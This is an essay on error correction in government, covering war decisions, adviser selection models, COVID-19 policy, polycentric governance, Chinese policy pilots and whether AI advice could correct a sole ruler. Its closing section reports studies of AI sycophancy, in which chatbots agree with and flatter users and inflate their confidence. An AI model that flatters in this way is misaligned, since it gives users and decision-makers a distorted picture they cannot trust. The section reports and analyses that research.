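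*How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (Downes 2009) showed that the link between democracy and victory is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes draws. In Desch's count, treating the three draws as failures to win would lower the democracies' success rate from 82 to 74 percent. The draws Downes added include the Vietnam War. By his account, President Lyndon Johnson's senior officials knew in 1965 that escalation promised a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic program. Accountability to voters should have made him cautious, but it pushed him toward a war he did not expect to win.

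In his reply, Reiter called Vietnam a possible exception and noted that Downes did not claim such cases were common. He also defended judging wars by whether armies achieved their military goals. Judging them by long-term benefit would turn some democratic victories into draws, but it would also turn Germany's conquests of 1939–41 and Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 into defeats. But a count of military victories can miss large mistakes. Saddam Hussein's army collapsed in 2003 much as American planners expected, but they drastically underestimated what would come afterward.

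Reiter concedes two weaknesses in the theory. Civilian leaders who know little about military matters may accept their generals' advice uncritically, as he thinks Israel's did before the 1982 invasion of Lebanon. Governments also plan some wars in secret to surprise the enemy, which prevents the public debate that is supposed to expose a foolish plan. Reiter and Stam found that when democracies act covertly, they behave more like non-democracies, attacking other democracies and starting hopeless ventures. Their leaders still face elections, which suggests that elections restrain leaders much less when voters do not know what the government is doing.

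### How advice reaches the person who decides

Since 1945, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. The political scientist Tyler Jost thinks that how leaders organize their diplomats, soldiers and spies explains much of the difference between good and bad decisions. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025) reviews his book on the subject, which covers 152 countries from 1946 to 2015.

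Jost calls institutions "integrated" when officials can speak to the leader and also check one another's information. In "siloed" institutions, each agency reports to the leader separately, so the others can't correct its information. In "fragmented" institutions, the leader shuts officials out of the decision, and they have little reason to gather good information. States with integrated institutions achieved their goals in crises more often than other states did. In Mastro's reading, the design of these institutions predicted success better than whether the country was a democracy.

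The case studies support this, since some of the worst decisions came from elected leaders. India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru sidelined his defense advisers before the 1962 war with China. Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved the 1999 Kargil operation with no good way to check what the army told him. Mao had fairly integrated institutions at first, but he cut himself off from officials during the Cultural Revolution and misjudged how the Soviet Union would react to a border clash in 1969. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises* (Jost, 2023) finds the same pattern in the 2001 dispute over an American surveillance plane, when no single ruler dominated China as Mao had.

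Jost and Downes disagree about Johnson. According to Jost, Johnson decided on poor information because he had replaced the formal National Security Council with small lunches, while Downes holds that the administration understood the odds. If Downes is right, better institutions would have informed Johnson better, but he would still have fought the Vietnam War. Mastro adds that officials can be wrong too, and that leaders tend to fit new information into what they already believe. The statistical comparison is also weaker because leaders choose their own institutions. A leader secure enough to tolerate well-informed officials may also be better able to avoid bad crises.

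Jost's findings give some reason to hope that one decision-maker can be well advised, because an autocrat can have integrated institutions. But competent, well-connected officials can embarrass or depose a leader. Leaders who fear this often accept worse information to stay safe, and nobody can stop an unconstrained ruler from doing so.

### Why a rational ruler might prefer incompetent advisers

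*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) gives a formal version of this trade-off. In its model, the ruler deliberately appoints people who have little information to give, unlike in the dictator's dilemma.

In each period the ruler is vulnerable with probability *q*, but does not know when. A safe policy protects the ruler but lowers the ruler's payoff by *C*. A risky policy does not lower the payoff, but the ruler falls if vulnerable. The ruler appoints an adviser whose information is correct with probability *θ*, which ranges from ½ (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty). Some advisers would do well under the opposition, and the ruler cannot tell which. Such an adviser may see danger but report that the ruler is safe, so that the ruler chooses the risky policy and falls.

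Suppose that *q* is 0.3, that half of all potential advisers sympathize with the opposition, and that a new regime would pay them one and a half times their present wage. An adviser who lies and sees the ruler survive gets nothing. A perfectly informed sympathizer who sees danger knows that the lie will work, and so tells it. An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time is less sure. By Bayes' rule, when that adviser sees danger, the chance that the ruler really is vulnerable is

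0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 percent.

The less competent adviser would therefore earn about 0.95 of a wage on average by lying (0.63 × 1.5) and a full wage for certain by being honest, so this adviser stays loyal.

| | Perfectly informed adviser | Adviser who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler falls | 15% | 6% |
| Ruler pays for the safe policy | 15% | 38% |
| Ruler chooses the wrong policy | 15% | 20% |

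The weaker adviser leads the ruler into more wrong policies but fewer fatal ones, so which adviser the ruler prefers depends on how bad it would be to lose power. In this example, the ruler is better off with the able adviser if losing power is twice as bad as the safe policy, and with the weaker one if it is five times as bad. At about 2.6 times, the ruler does equally well with either.

A ruler who represses the opposition faces fewer challenges in the next period but has more to fear from losing office. A successor has more reason to execute a fallen ruler with a record of repression, who might return to power and repress again. The ruler therefore chooses more loyal and less able advisers, and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin predict that dictators may begin with brilliant people around them and end with mediocre ones. They mention Francisco Franco as an apparent exception, because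 he brought in competent economists late in his rule, but point out that repression in Spain had fallen sharply by then.

Egorov and Sonin apply the model to Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022. Over more than two decades, he came to rely on old personal connections instead of professional officials, and he gave senior posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported it. Koning described the invasion as a failure after two weeks, citing supply columns stuck without fuel and resistance that Putin had not expected. Almost a million Russians left the country in the first two years of the war. Four years after the invasion, Egorov and Sonin thought no one could yet say exactly how the war would end, but they were confident that it had badly damaged the regime.

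The model explains why Putin might have had poor advisers better than it explains the invasion. In the model, advisers mislead the ruler about threats to his own position, but Egorov and Sonin do not think anyone betrayed Putin over Ukraine. They argue that advisers chosen for loyalty will also be bad at judging other questions, such as how hard Ukrainians would fight. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is accounts by journalists and historians, and their other examples, from Nicholas II to Saddam Hussein, are again famous disasters. The model also shows that a ruler can rationally choose ignorance because he judges himself safer without capable advisers, so offering him more capable ones would not help.

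### COVID-19

Almost every government faced COVID-19 within the same few months, and China's response included some of the worst and best decisions of the pandemic. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with an illness resembling SARS. Police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumors. Local officials then reported no new cases for much of the first half of January, while the province held its annual political meetings. Doctors had already noticed the harm, but the government was slow to correct its course because officials suppressed their reports.

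The central government publicly confirmed on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later it sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million, which few governments could have done so quickly. Central control helped with this last step of correction, but it had hindered an earlier one. Shengjie Lai and colleagues modeled the outbreak in 2020 and estimated that the same measures would have prevented 66 percent of China's cases if they had begun one week earlier, and 95 percent if three weeks earlier.

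The measures worked for almost three years. In early December 2022, China's official death toll was still below 6,000, while the American toll had passed a million. Falsified figures cannot explain most of this gap. Jiangmei Liu and colleagues used death registrations to show that Wuhan had about 6,000 excess deaths in the first three months of 2020, well above the COVID-19 toll officials first reported there. But they also found that mortality in the rest of China was slightly lower than normal.

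By 2022 the virus had become much more contagious and lockdowns were failing to contain it. The danger was clear that spring, when an outbreak among poorly vaccinated old people in Hong Kong briefly produced one of the highest death rates in the world. The government in Beijing kept its policy of eliminating every outbreak and put far more effort into testing and lockdowns than into vaccinating the old. In late November only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. Protests broke out in several cities that month, and on December 7 the government dropped most of its restrictions, in winter and with little preparation.

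Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that there were 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the next two months. They inferred this from university obituaries and internet searches, because China had not published adequate figures, and the plausible range is 0.7 to 4.4 million. The central estimate is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people. The United States had recorded about 330 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 by the end of 2022, so China probably still did considerably better overall. But many of the deaths in its final wave were avoidable, because the government had had two years to vaccinate the people most at risk.

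Official COVID-19 death counts made autocracies look more successful than they were. Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper (2022) compared official deaths with estimates of excess mortality and found a larger gap in autocracies. Using excess mortality avoids part of this problem, but it has to be estimated where governments publish no reliable death registrations. Vageesh Jain and colleagues (2022) linked more democratic government to fewer excess deaths. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and found no clear relationship between democracy and infections or deaths. They did find lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another, and where there was less corruption.

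New Zealand acted quickly at the start, as China did, but lifted its restrictions much more safely. It closed its border in March 2020, eliminated the virus for long periods, and began to reopen in 2022, after vaccinating about 90 percent of its teenagers and adults. It had almost no excess deaths over the first three years of the pandemic. Its border was unusually easy to close because it is a remote island country. But its government also imposed a strict lockdown within weeks while facing a free press, courts that later ruled part of the lockdown order unlawful, and an election that same year.

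## What polycentric governance has been shown to do

The United States handled the start of the pandemic badly, partly because it depended on one source of tests. In early February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out kits that gave unreliable results in many state laboratories. University and hospital laboratories could make their own tests, but federal rules kept most of them from using these on patients until February 29. The Food and Drug Administration then made the opposite mistake in March, when it let companies sell antibody tests without first showing that they worked. Many of these tests did not work, and in May the agency began requiring evidence again.

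It would probably have been better to let many laboratories develop tests while one agency checked them quickly. That arrangement is an example of polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-making centers act under common rules, often at different scales.

### From city services to shared resources

In the mid-twentieth century, many American reformers wanted to merge the cities, counties and special districts of each metropolitan area into a single government, because they thought having so many separate ones was chaotic. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) disagreed. They called such areas polycentric and argued that separate governments could work as a system if they competed, signed contracts with one another and had somewhere to settle disputes. They said researchers would have to find out case by case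 whether formally independent governments really acted independently.

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent Ostrom's wife and collaborator, spent much of her career studying first water supplies and police, then common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. She shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics. It is hard to keep people away from a common-pool resource, and whatever one person takes is lost to everyone else. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders sharing an open pasture would inevitably ruin it, and many officials concluded that governments had to take charge of such resources.

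Polycentric governance might reduce errors by drawing on local knowledge. Suppose three villages need water every 2, 5 and 8 days, and a central office that knows only the average gives each village water every 5 days. The squared errors are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. If the villages decide for themselves and each misjudges its needs by 2 days, the average squared error is 4. But if each misjudges by 3 days, it is 9, and the central rule does better. Local control therefore reduces errors when the differences between places are larger than the mistakes local people make.

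Independent governments can also try different policies at the same time. If one new policy in five works, a country that tries only one has a 20 percent chance of success, while ten regions that each try a different one have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one that works. The other regions benefit only if they can tell which policy worked and are willing to copy it.

Finally, one unit can serve as a backup when another fails, as other laboratories could have done in February 2020. A backup doesn't help if a single unit's mistake can harm everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

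### Small police departments and large ones

In the early 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues surveyed residents of three small communities near Indianapolis that had their own police, and of similar neighborhoods served by the city's police. People in the small communities reported fewer crimes against them and faster responses, and rated their police more highly.

A larger study covered 80 metropolitan areas. *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's (2009) Nobel lecture, reports that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same people, so there was little of the duplication reformers complained about. The most efficient departments produced more with the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few. For crime laboratories and radio communications, however, areas with only a few providers were more efficient. The results therefore support having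 many patrol forces that share a few laboratories, rather than making every service small.

These studies give good reason to doubt that merging police departments makes them more efficient. They provide less evidence about errors, because a department can keep more patrols on the street for the same money and still arrest the wrong people. People who chose to live in a small suburb may also differ from otherwise similar people in the city, which could bias the comparison.

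### Irrigation and the problem of choice

Ostrom and her colleagues also collected other researchers' case studies of irrigation systems. Farmers ran 25 of the systems, and 18 of these, or 72 percent, performed well. Government agencies ran 12. The lecture gives the number of these that performed well as seven, or 40 percent, but seven of 12 is 58 percent. With so few systems, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance whichever figure is right.

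Better evidence comes from Nepal, where Wai Fung Lam compared farmer-run irrigation systems with others on their physical condition, their crops and how much water reached the farmers at the far end of the canal. After he adjusted for environmental differences, the farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three measures. Later research expanded the data to 229 systems and confirmed that the farmer-run ones performed better. Farmers in those systems met regularly, made their own rules, appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers.

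But nobody assigned these systems to farmers or agencies at random. Farmers who built a canal and kept it running were probably good at cooperating already. An agency may have stepped in where farmers had failed, or where the site needed a large and expensive system. Canals that farmers built and then abandoned may not be in the data. Adjusting for the environment does not remove these differences, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if an agency handed its canals to farmers.

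Experiments avoid part of this problem, because the researcher decides which rules each group plays under. In one, Ostrom and her colleagues had eight people divide tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose return fell as the group put more into it. Suppose the private investment pays 5 per token and the shared one pays 23 − 0.25*X* per token, where *X* is the number of tokens the group puts into it. The shared investment then pays the group 23*X* − 0.25*X*² in total, so an extra token adds 23 − 0.5*X*. The group earns the most when *X* is 36, because an extra token then adds 5, the same as it would earn in the private investment.

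A person who has already invested *x* tokens bears only part of the loss caused by an extra token, which adds 23 − 0.25*X* − 0.25*x* to that person's return. If all eight invest the same amount, this equals 5 when each invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64. The group then earns 128 more from the shared investment than it would have from the private one, compared with 324 more at the best total.

Theory predicted these same totals, 36 and 64, for the real experiment. Without communication, participants put in even more than 64. When they could talk face to face, they earned much more, although nobody could enforce their promises. Groups that could talk and set up their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the maximum, but they had chosen to adopt fines, so this result has the same weakness as the field studies.

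Researchers in Colombia ran a similar experiment with villagers who depended on local forests. In five villages, participants could talk to one another. In five others, an outside rule required them to spend the ideal amount of time in the forest, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who could talk. This is fairly good evidence that a weakly enforced rule from above can do worse than local agreement, but it doesn't show how a well-enforced rule would do.

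### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common, and gave up because the rules varied so much. She then proposed eight more general principles in 1990, which separated long-lasting systems from failed ones. In their revised form they are:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more pay more.
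3. Most of the people affected can help change the rules.
4. Monitors who answer to the users watch both the users and the resource.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeat offenders.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organization govern it.

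Several of these principles help people notice and correct mistakes. Monitors can see that a fishery is shrinking, and the people who depend on it can change the rules without waiting for a distant official's approval.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found Ostrom's design principles well supported. Ostrom reported that, in an earlier version of the review, about two thirds of the studies found that robust systems followed most of the principles and failed ones did not. Researchers who found the principles inadequate often thought that successful systems were more flexible.

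The review shows that the principles and success tend to occur together, but not whether one causes the other. A community whose members trust one another, for example, will find it easier both to appoint monitors and to protect its forest. Most of the cases also concern a resource that people can see and measure, and whose users live near one another. Applying the findings to a technology that affects everyone would be a large extrapolation.

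Research on forests suggests that monitoring matters more than who owns the land. One comparison of 163 forests in several countries found no significant difference in density between 76 that governments had legally protected and 87 others. Another, of 178 groups of forest users, found denser forests where users monitored more, though people may also monitor a forest more closely when it is worth protecting. Ostrom did not think decentralization was a cure in itself. She cited research in which stable forests came under threat after a government decentralized from above without keeping local officials and users informed.

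### Why independent governments may experiment too little

The American judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could act as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. But each state has a reason to wait and let another state take the risk of trying a policy first.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models this problem with two districts. An experiment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a successful policy is worth 1 to each district that uses it. Suppose the districts are identical, *p* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.3. A district on its own should experiment, because the expected gain of 0.4 is more than the cost of 0.3. If its neighbor is already experimenting, its own experiment helps only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails. The chance of that is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.24, so the expected gain is now less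 than the cost and the district waits.

The second experiment would still have been worthwhile for the two districts together, since it is worth 0.24 to each, or 0.48 in total. So independent districts experiment too little whenever *k* is between *p*(1 − *p*) and 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Districts with different needs have less reason to wait, because a neighbor's policy suits them less well. But Callander and Harstad found that a district may deliberately choose a policy its neighbor will dislike, so that the neighbor has to run its own experiment. The districts then learn less from each other than they could.

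Their remedy is for a central government to later impose one district's policy on everyone, which gives each district a reason to find a policy that works and that others can accept. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2015) cites the example of Massachusetts's health insurance reform under Governor Mitt Romney, parts of which later became national policy. The disadvantage is that some districts will have to adopt a policy that suits them badly.

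In a model of elections, Cai and Treisman (2007, *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*) found that centralized democracies usually experiment too much and decentralized ones too little. Models like this depend heavily on their assumptions, but they give little reason to expect independent governments to experiment the right amount without some coordination.

### Whether governments copy what works

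American states sometimes learn from one another. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied changes to a children's health insurance program between 1998 and 2001 and found that states were more likely to copy successful policies than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs.

Evidence over a longer period is less encouraging. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies over seven decades. From 1950 to 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states already had. That may reflect learning, but neighboring states also tend to have similar problems and voters. Since 2000, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party had already adopted the policy. If states now copy mainly from their political allies, they learn less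 from the other party's successes and failures, and the fifty states may provide far fewer than fifty independent experiments.

Governments also copy policies for reasons that have little to do with whether the policies work. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of state lotteries. When neighboring states began selling tickets, some states started their own lotteries because they feared their residents would spend money across the border.

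### China's pilots

China's one-party state has run one of the largest programs of policy trials in history, which challenges the idea that experimentation requires independent governments. The central government typically chooses a few places to try a policy, often repeats the trial elsewhere, and then decides whether to extend the policy nationwide.

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) identified 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020. About 46 percent of the policies never became national, which suggests the government wasn't just testing policies it had already decided to adopt, though it doesn't show that the government dropped the right ones.

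In 80.7 percent of the experiments, the places chosen were richer on average than those left out, even though the government's guidelines call for representative test sites. Wang and Yang traced nearly half of this bias to officials' incentives. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion took part in more experiments, and those who took part in successful ones were more likely to be promoted. When a new minister took office, provinces where that minister had worked received 28.8 percent more of the ministry's experiments.

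Local officials also helped the trials to succeed. Local governments spent about 5 percent more on the policy area during an experiment, but spending did not rise in the same way when the policy went national. The central government did not fully account for such advantages. If a test county's land revenue doubled in a given year, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, although the windfall had nothing to do with how well the policy worked.

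The effects on economic growth were 74 percent smaller when policies spread beyond the test sites, so a policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in a trial would add only about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Some of this drop may be due to chance, because the trials with the best results probably include some that were lucky. A later version of the study (Wang and Yang, 2025) has the same main findings about biased sites, extra effort and Beijing's failure to allow for them.

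This resembles the false harvest reports of 1958 on a much smaller scale. But a biased trial is probably better than none, because a failed pilot usually harms only the places that tried it, while the Great Leap put most of the countryside into communes within months. One experiment that gave county governments more control over their finances helped richer counties and hurt poorer ones. Wang and Yang estimate that its net effect nationwide would have been about zero. The early test sites were mostly rich, but later rounds included poorer counties, and in 2015 the experiment ended without becoming national policy. The trials may have prevented a mistake, though they took more than a decade. Wang and Yang did not test whether China would have done worse without any pilots.

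### Local initiative that the center can withdraw

Many Chinese policies began with local governments. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) used 3.7 million documents to trace 115,679 policies between 2004 and 2020. Of the policies that local governments were carrying out, 82 percent had begun locally. One of China's most important reforms, the return from collective to household farming, also began locally. In *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, Chen, Li and Zhu found that the counties that adopted such reforms early were usually politically marginal, which suggests that they could take risks because Beijing was not watching them closely.

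After 2013 the central government took more control. Officials who invented policies no longer had a better chance of promotion, while those who most actively carried out Beijing's orders now did. Local governments became about twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in a shorter article with the same title, report that industrial policies from the center fit local industries and investment 18 to 22 percent less well than local policies did. For example, some provinces with little wind built wind farms that could not pay for themselves.

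One clear benefit of centralization was that it got around officials' reluctance to copy ideas from rivals for the same promotion. Copying an idea would have helped the rival who introduced it. Shanghai auctioned car license plates, for example, but Beijing's city government chose a lottery. When the order comes from the center, no rival gets the credit. Luo and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the costs of centralizing were more than four times the benefits, with about 400 billion yuan in lost output.

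That estimate is rough and covers only industrial policy. It measures a policy's fit with a region partly by the industries already there, which counts against a central plan to build new ones. It also leaves out possible benefits of central control, such as national security. Still, the study is unusual in comparing more and less centralized policymaking within one country under one party.

China's local governments had considerable freedom before 2013, but their system was not polycentric in the Ostroms' sense, because Beijing could take that freedom back, and did. A single ruler can get some of the advantages of local knowledge and parallel trials by permitting local governments to experiment, but nobody can stop the ruler from ending the experiments, even if they are working.

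### When polycentric systems fail

Independent governments have little reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on their neighbors. On the California coast, private companies and cities pumped so much groundwater from one basin that seawater began to seep in. No pumper could solve the problem alone. Ostrom described how the users met in a water association, fought in court, and went to the legislature and then the voters to create a special district to replenish the basin. The district covered the whole problem but had only that one job. Nobody has found an equally simple solution for the atmosphere, because no legislature or court has authority over everyone who pollutes it.

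Competition can also push standards down. Suppose two states each get a benefit of 3 if both keep strict pollution rules. If only one relaxes its rules, it attracts the other's factories and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both relax them, each gets 1. Each state does better by relaxing its rules whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* notes that lawmakers may hold back labor and environmental rules for fear of losing businesses. Companies racing to develop AI may face similar pressure. Competition does not always lower standards, however. Carmakers have often built cars to California's stricter emission standards to avoid losing such a large market.

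When several bodies share a task, each may leave it to another. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from a local river without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. The city, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency all had some responsibility for the water. The agency's inspector general found that in June 2015 its regional office had enough information and authority to issue an emergency order. The agency issued the order seven months later, partly because regional officials believed that the state's actions prevented them from stepping in.

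Flint was also less independent than its institutions made it appear. In March 2015 its elected council voted 7 to 1 to return to the old water supply, but a state-appointed emergency manager had the final say and refused. That autumn, researchers from Virginia Tech and a local pediatrician published evidence of the contamination, and the city switched back in October. Outsiders who were free to test the water and publish the results caught an error that three levels of government had let continue for a year and a half.

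Tiffany Morrison and colleagues (2019) argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that researchers have paid too little attention to such differences in power. A formally independent body may rely on another for money, or have no influence over which problems get attention. Counting decision centers would then overstate how many could refuse or correct a bad policy.

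Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby (2019), in *Polycentric Systems of Governance*, distinguish what makes a system polycentric from what helps it work well. A polycentric system has several overlapping centers that can make their own decisions and take one another into account. It is more likely to work if the centers' boundaries match the problem, common rules bind them all, and they have ways to learn from one another and settle disputes. People must also be able to hold the decision-makers accountable, which Flint's residents could not do through their council. Carlisle and Gruby derived these conditions from theory and earlier case studies, and did not estimate how much each one matters or how often a system that meets them all still fails.

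## Whether AI advice would correct a single decision-maker's errors

Many of the rulers who made disastrous decisions depended on people who had reasons to mislead them. Chinese officials inflated harvest figures because reporting accurate ones could end their careers. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler picks weak advisers because able ones might benefit from his fall.

A controller with advanced AI might escape both problems. An AI system could estimate a harvest from satellite images and sales records without asking a provincial leader, much as Martinez used night-time light to check official growth figures. It also has no career to protect, and a new regime could not tempt it with a higher wage, so the controller would no longer have to choose between able advisers and loyal ones.

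The possibility that AI advice would correct a ruler's errors is the best objection to arguments from the historical record, because it explains why a future ruler might avoid serious errors even though past rulers made them. The advice would work only if the AI system received the facts and reported them accurately, and the ruler acted on the report.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that a central authority could get the facts even if everyone was honest. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he distinguished scientific knowledge, which a well-chosen committee of experts might collect, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place." For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle and whose skills could be better used.

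Hayek argued that knowledge of local circumstances cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians must combine things that differ in location or quality. A table may show that a province has a thousand tractors, but not that forty of them are waiting for the same spare part. Circumstances also change daily, so the person on the spot has to make many of the decisions.

That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which Hayek thought prices supplied. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere buy less of it, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. By this argument, closing the grain markets would have left the Chinese government short of information in 1958 even if no official had lied.

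### How AI may weaken Hayek's argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI removes two of the obstacles to central control by turning local know-how into data that a headquarters can store and copy, and by letting the headquarters process far more of it than any group of people could. Walmart did something similar with older technology. From 1987 it linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and by 1991 its computers were generating a separate replenishment order for each store. Central managers, not store managers, chose what each store would stock.

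Their model compares firms in which headquarters owns the local assets with firms in which the local managers do. Managers who own their assets have more reason to invest effort, because they keep something if they fall out with headquarters. Central ownership has the advantage of coordination. Suppose there are *N* managers, and headquarters can process information about *K* of their operations. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on an investment, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could produce without headquarters. If the managers are alike and their knowledge is transferable, central ownership is certain to produce more when

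λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 shops, α = 0.2, and coordination that raises returns by half (λ = 1.5), the right-hand side is 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 shops, so the condition fails. It holds once headquarters can handle 81. AI would raise *K* and so make central ownership worthwhile in more industries.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to remain local. AI systems may handle rare situations badly because they have little data on them, and people on site may react better in turbulent times. The two think such cases will become rarer as AI improves. They also cite the growing share of American retail sales going to large chains, though they present this only as consistent with their theory.

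The model shows when central ownership produces more, but it does not account for a headquarters that misreads its data or pursues a foolish aim. The Walmart example also leaves much of Hayek's argument unanswered, because Walmart buys from suppliers at prices that markets help to set, and its customers can go to another shop if it stocks the wrong goods. A single controller of a whole economy would have neither advantage. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* adds that some information exists only because somebody has a decision to make, so Hayek's complaint was about more than how slowly information traveled. For example, a farmer who no longer chooses what to plant has little reason to notice which field drains badly.

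Goldfarb argues in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that AI could just as easily move power away from the center. Headquarters has its own know-how, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, and AI could give it to a local restaurant owner. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of the firm. However, his argument about decentralization depends on many people having access to advanced AI, which a sole controller could deny them.

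### When the data repeat the ruler's beliefs

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make an autocrat's picture of the world less accurate. Governments adjust their policies after seeing the results. In a democracy, people can protest against a hiring algorithm that discriminates against their group, with some chance of success, but in an autocracy fewer people can safely point out the bias. If the police train a system on arrest records to find likely dissidents, it will send them to groups they already suspect. They will make more arrests there, and the new records will seem to confirm the suspicion.

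The errors in their other examples arose without AI. During China's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and many of them fell back into poverty. An AI system trained on those statistics would have indicated that the campaign was working.

Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims." In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he described a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang that offers better evidence. Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a censorship model that a Chinese company had used in practice. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains, people under censorship avoid dangerous subjects or use coded language, so the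 posts used to train a model contain few examples of open dissent. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell further in crises, when people said what they really thought.

Adding more Chinese posts barely improved the model, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it considerably. The censors therefore did better by using information from freer countries, a source that would not exist under a singleton.

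Yang's test concerns opinions, which people may hide. AI would probably be much better at telling a ruler how much wheat is growing than how many people would support a rebellion, because crops can be measured without relying on what people are willing to say. It could have exposed the false harvest figures of 1958 even in a country where nobody dared to complain.

Even with good data, a government that uses AI to look for enemies has to decide how much suspicion is enough. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls this a calibration dilemma. Suppose a country of 10 million has 1,000 real plotters. A system that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will list 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A stricter setting that catches half of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else will list only about 10,000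 innocent people, but it will miss 500 plotters.

Propaganda can also affect models that a government does not run. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models gave answers more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That comparison is only a correlation, but they also traced Chinese state media into the models' training data. They ran their tests in 2023 and 2024. In a later update, co-author Solomon Messing found that newer models could complete phrases from state media more often than the older ones.

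Developers' deliberate choices may contribute more to a model's censorship than its training data does. *Inside the black box* (2026) describes a study by Jennifer Pan and a colleague in which Chinese models gave more censored answers even in English, which offers a wider range of training sources. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for private use, much as some autocrats run opinion polls that only officials may read. But that model would still have to learn citizens' opinions from people who are afraid to express them.

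### Advice that agrees with the user

Fear is only one reason for telling a superior what he wants to hear. Prendergast's yes-men slant their reports because the supervisor judges their work by his own opinion. Chatbots learn to agree too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

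In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more, so a ruler might well choose a flattering adviser over an honest one.

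In a Princeton experiment, which Marcus discussed in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Ordinary chatbots made people more confident and less likely to find the rule, about as much as chatbots instructed to flatter did. People who instead saw examples drawn at random from those that fit the rule found it five times as often.

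Flattery can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a ruler thinks a policy has a 60 percent chance of working, and an honest adviser would judge it correctly 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the honest adviser's approval raises the chance to 86 percent. If the adviser instead approves automatically half the time and gives an honest judgment otherwise, approval raises it only to 69 percent. After three approvals, each based on fresh evidence, a ruler who does not know the adviser does this will be 99 percent sure when he should be 84 percent sure.

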